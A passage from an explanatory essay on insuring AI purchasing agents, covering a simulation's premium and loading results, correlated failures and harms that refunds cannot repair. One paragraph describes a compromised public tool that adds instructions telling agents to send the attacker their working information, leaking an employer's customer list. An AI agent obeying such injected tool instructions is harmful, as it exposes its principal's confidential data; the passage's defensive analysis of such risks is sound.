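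These reductions overstate the benefit because the measure of loss leaves out premiums. A manufacturer that pays $736 every month and claims once in two years has smaller uninsured losses but may spend more overall. Insurance is still valuable if the company could not survive a sudden loss of $15,000. The simulation also counted fewer failures partly because some risky jobs never went ahead. The rule that sellers avoid high collateral was an assumption.

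The underwriter lost $1,412 when it charged no loading, and Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that a loading is necessary. With perfect estimates, the formula sets premiums equal to average payouts, so a loss this small could easily be bad luck. An insurer needs a reserve against bad luck, but this single result does not show how large the loading should be.

A more informative test made the underwriter miss every risk. The underwriter then gave cover away, and 82% of jobs used it. Users' losses fell by up to 91%, but the underwriter lost $67,483. Such a policy protects users well only until the underwriter runs out of money. A manufacturer should therefore check the underwriter's reserves and be suspicious of very cheap cover.

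The simulation drew each failure independently, but many real agents share a model and could fail together. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 advances of $1,000 without collateral and expects 1% to fail, for a loss of $10,000. If a faully model update makes 20% fail in the same week, the underwriter owes $200,000. Hua and colleagues argue that estimating risk is the main obstacle, and they did not base their simulation's failure rates on real deals. Until insurers have data from real deals, they will probably charge much more than their expected losses or cover only small amounts.

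### Losses that a refund cannot repair

If the sales agent persuades the purchasing agent to send it confidential drawings, the supplier can refund all the money and still have the drawings. Hua and colleagues note that some harms, including loss of privacy and damage to a person's reputation, have no agreed price. An underwriter can offer a fixed sum for these harms, but the payment does not make the information secret again.

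The leak may not involve the supplier. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could compromise a public tool that many agents use. The tool would keep returning correct answers but add instructions to send the attacker a copy of the agent's working information. A purchasing agent that followed those instructions could buy good brackets at a fair price and still leak its employer's customer list.

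The manufacturer has to prevent such losses by limiting what its agent knows and can send. It can give the agent a simplified drawing for the quote and release the full one only after signing a contract. It can keep its highest acceptable price in the permissions system, which approves or rejects an offer without showing the agent the figure. It also needs to limit the number of offers, or a seller could start high and lower its price in small steps until the system accepted.

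Goods that could injure someone need stricter checks than their price alone would justify. A $4 bracket that breaks while holding a 300 kg pump above a walkway could kill someone. A $1,000 cap on the order doesn't limit that harm, and a refund comes too late. Before installing any of these brackets, the manufacturer should load a random sample of them until they break, even if the supplier has never had a bad report.
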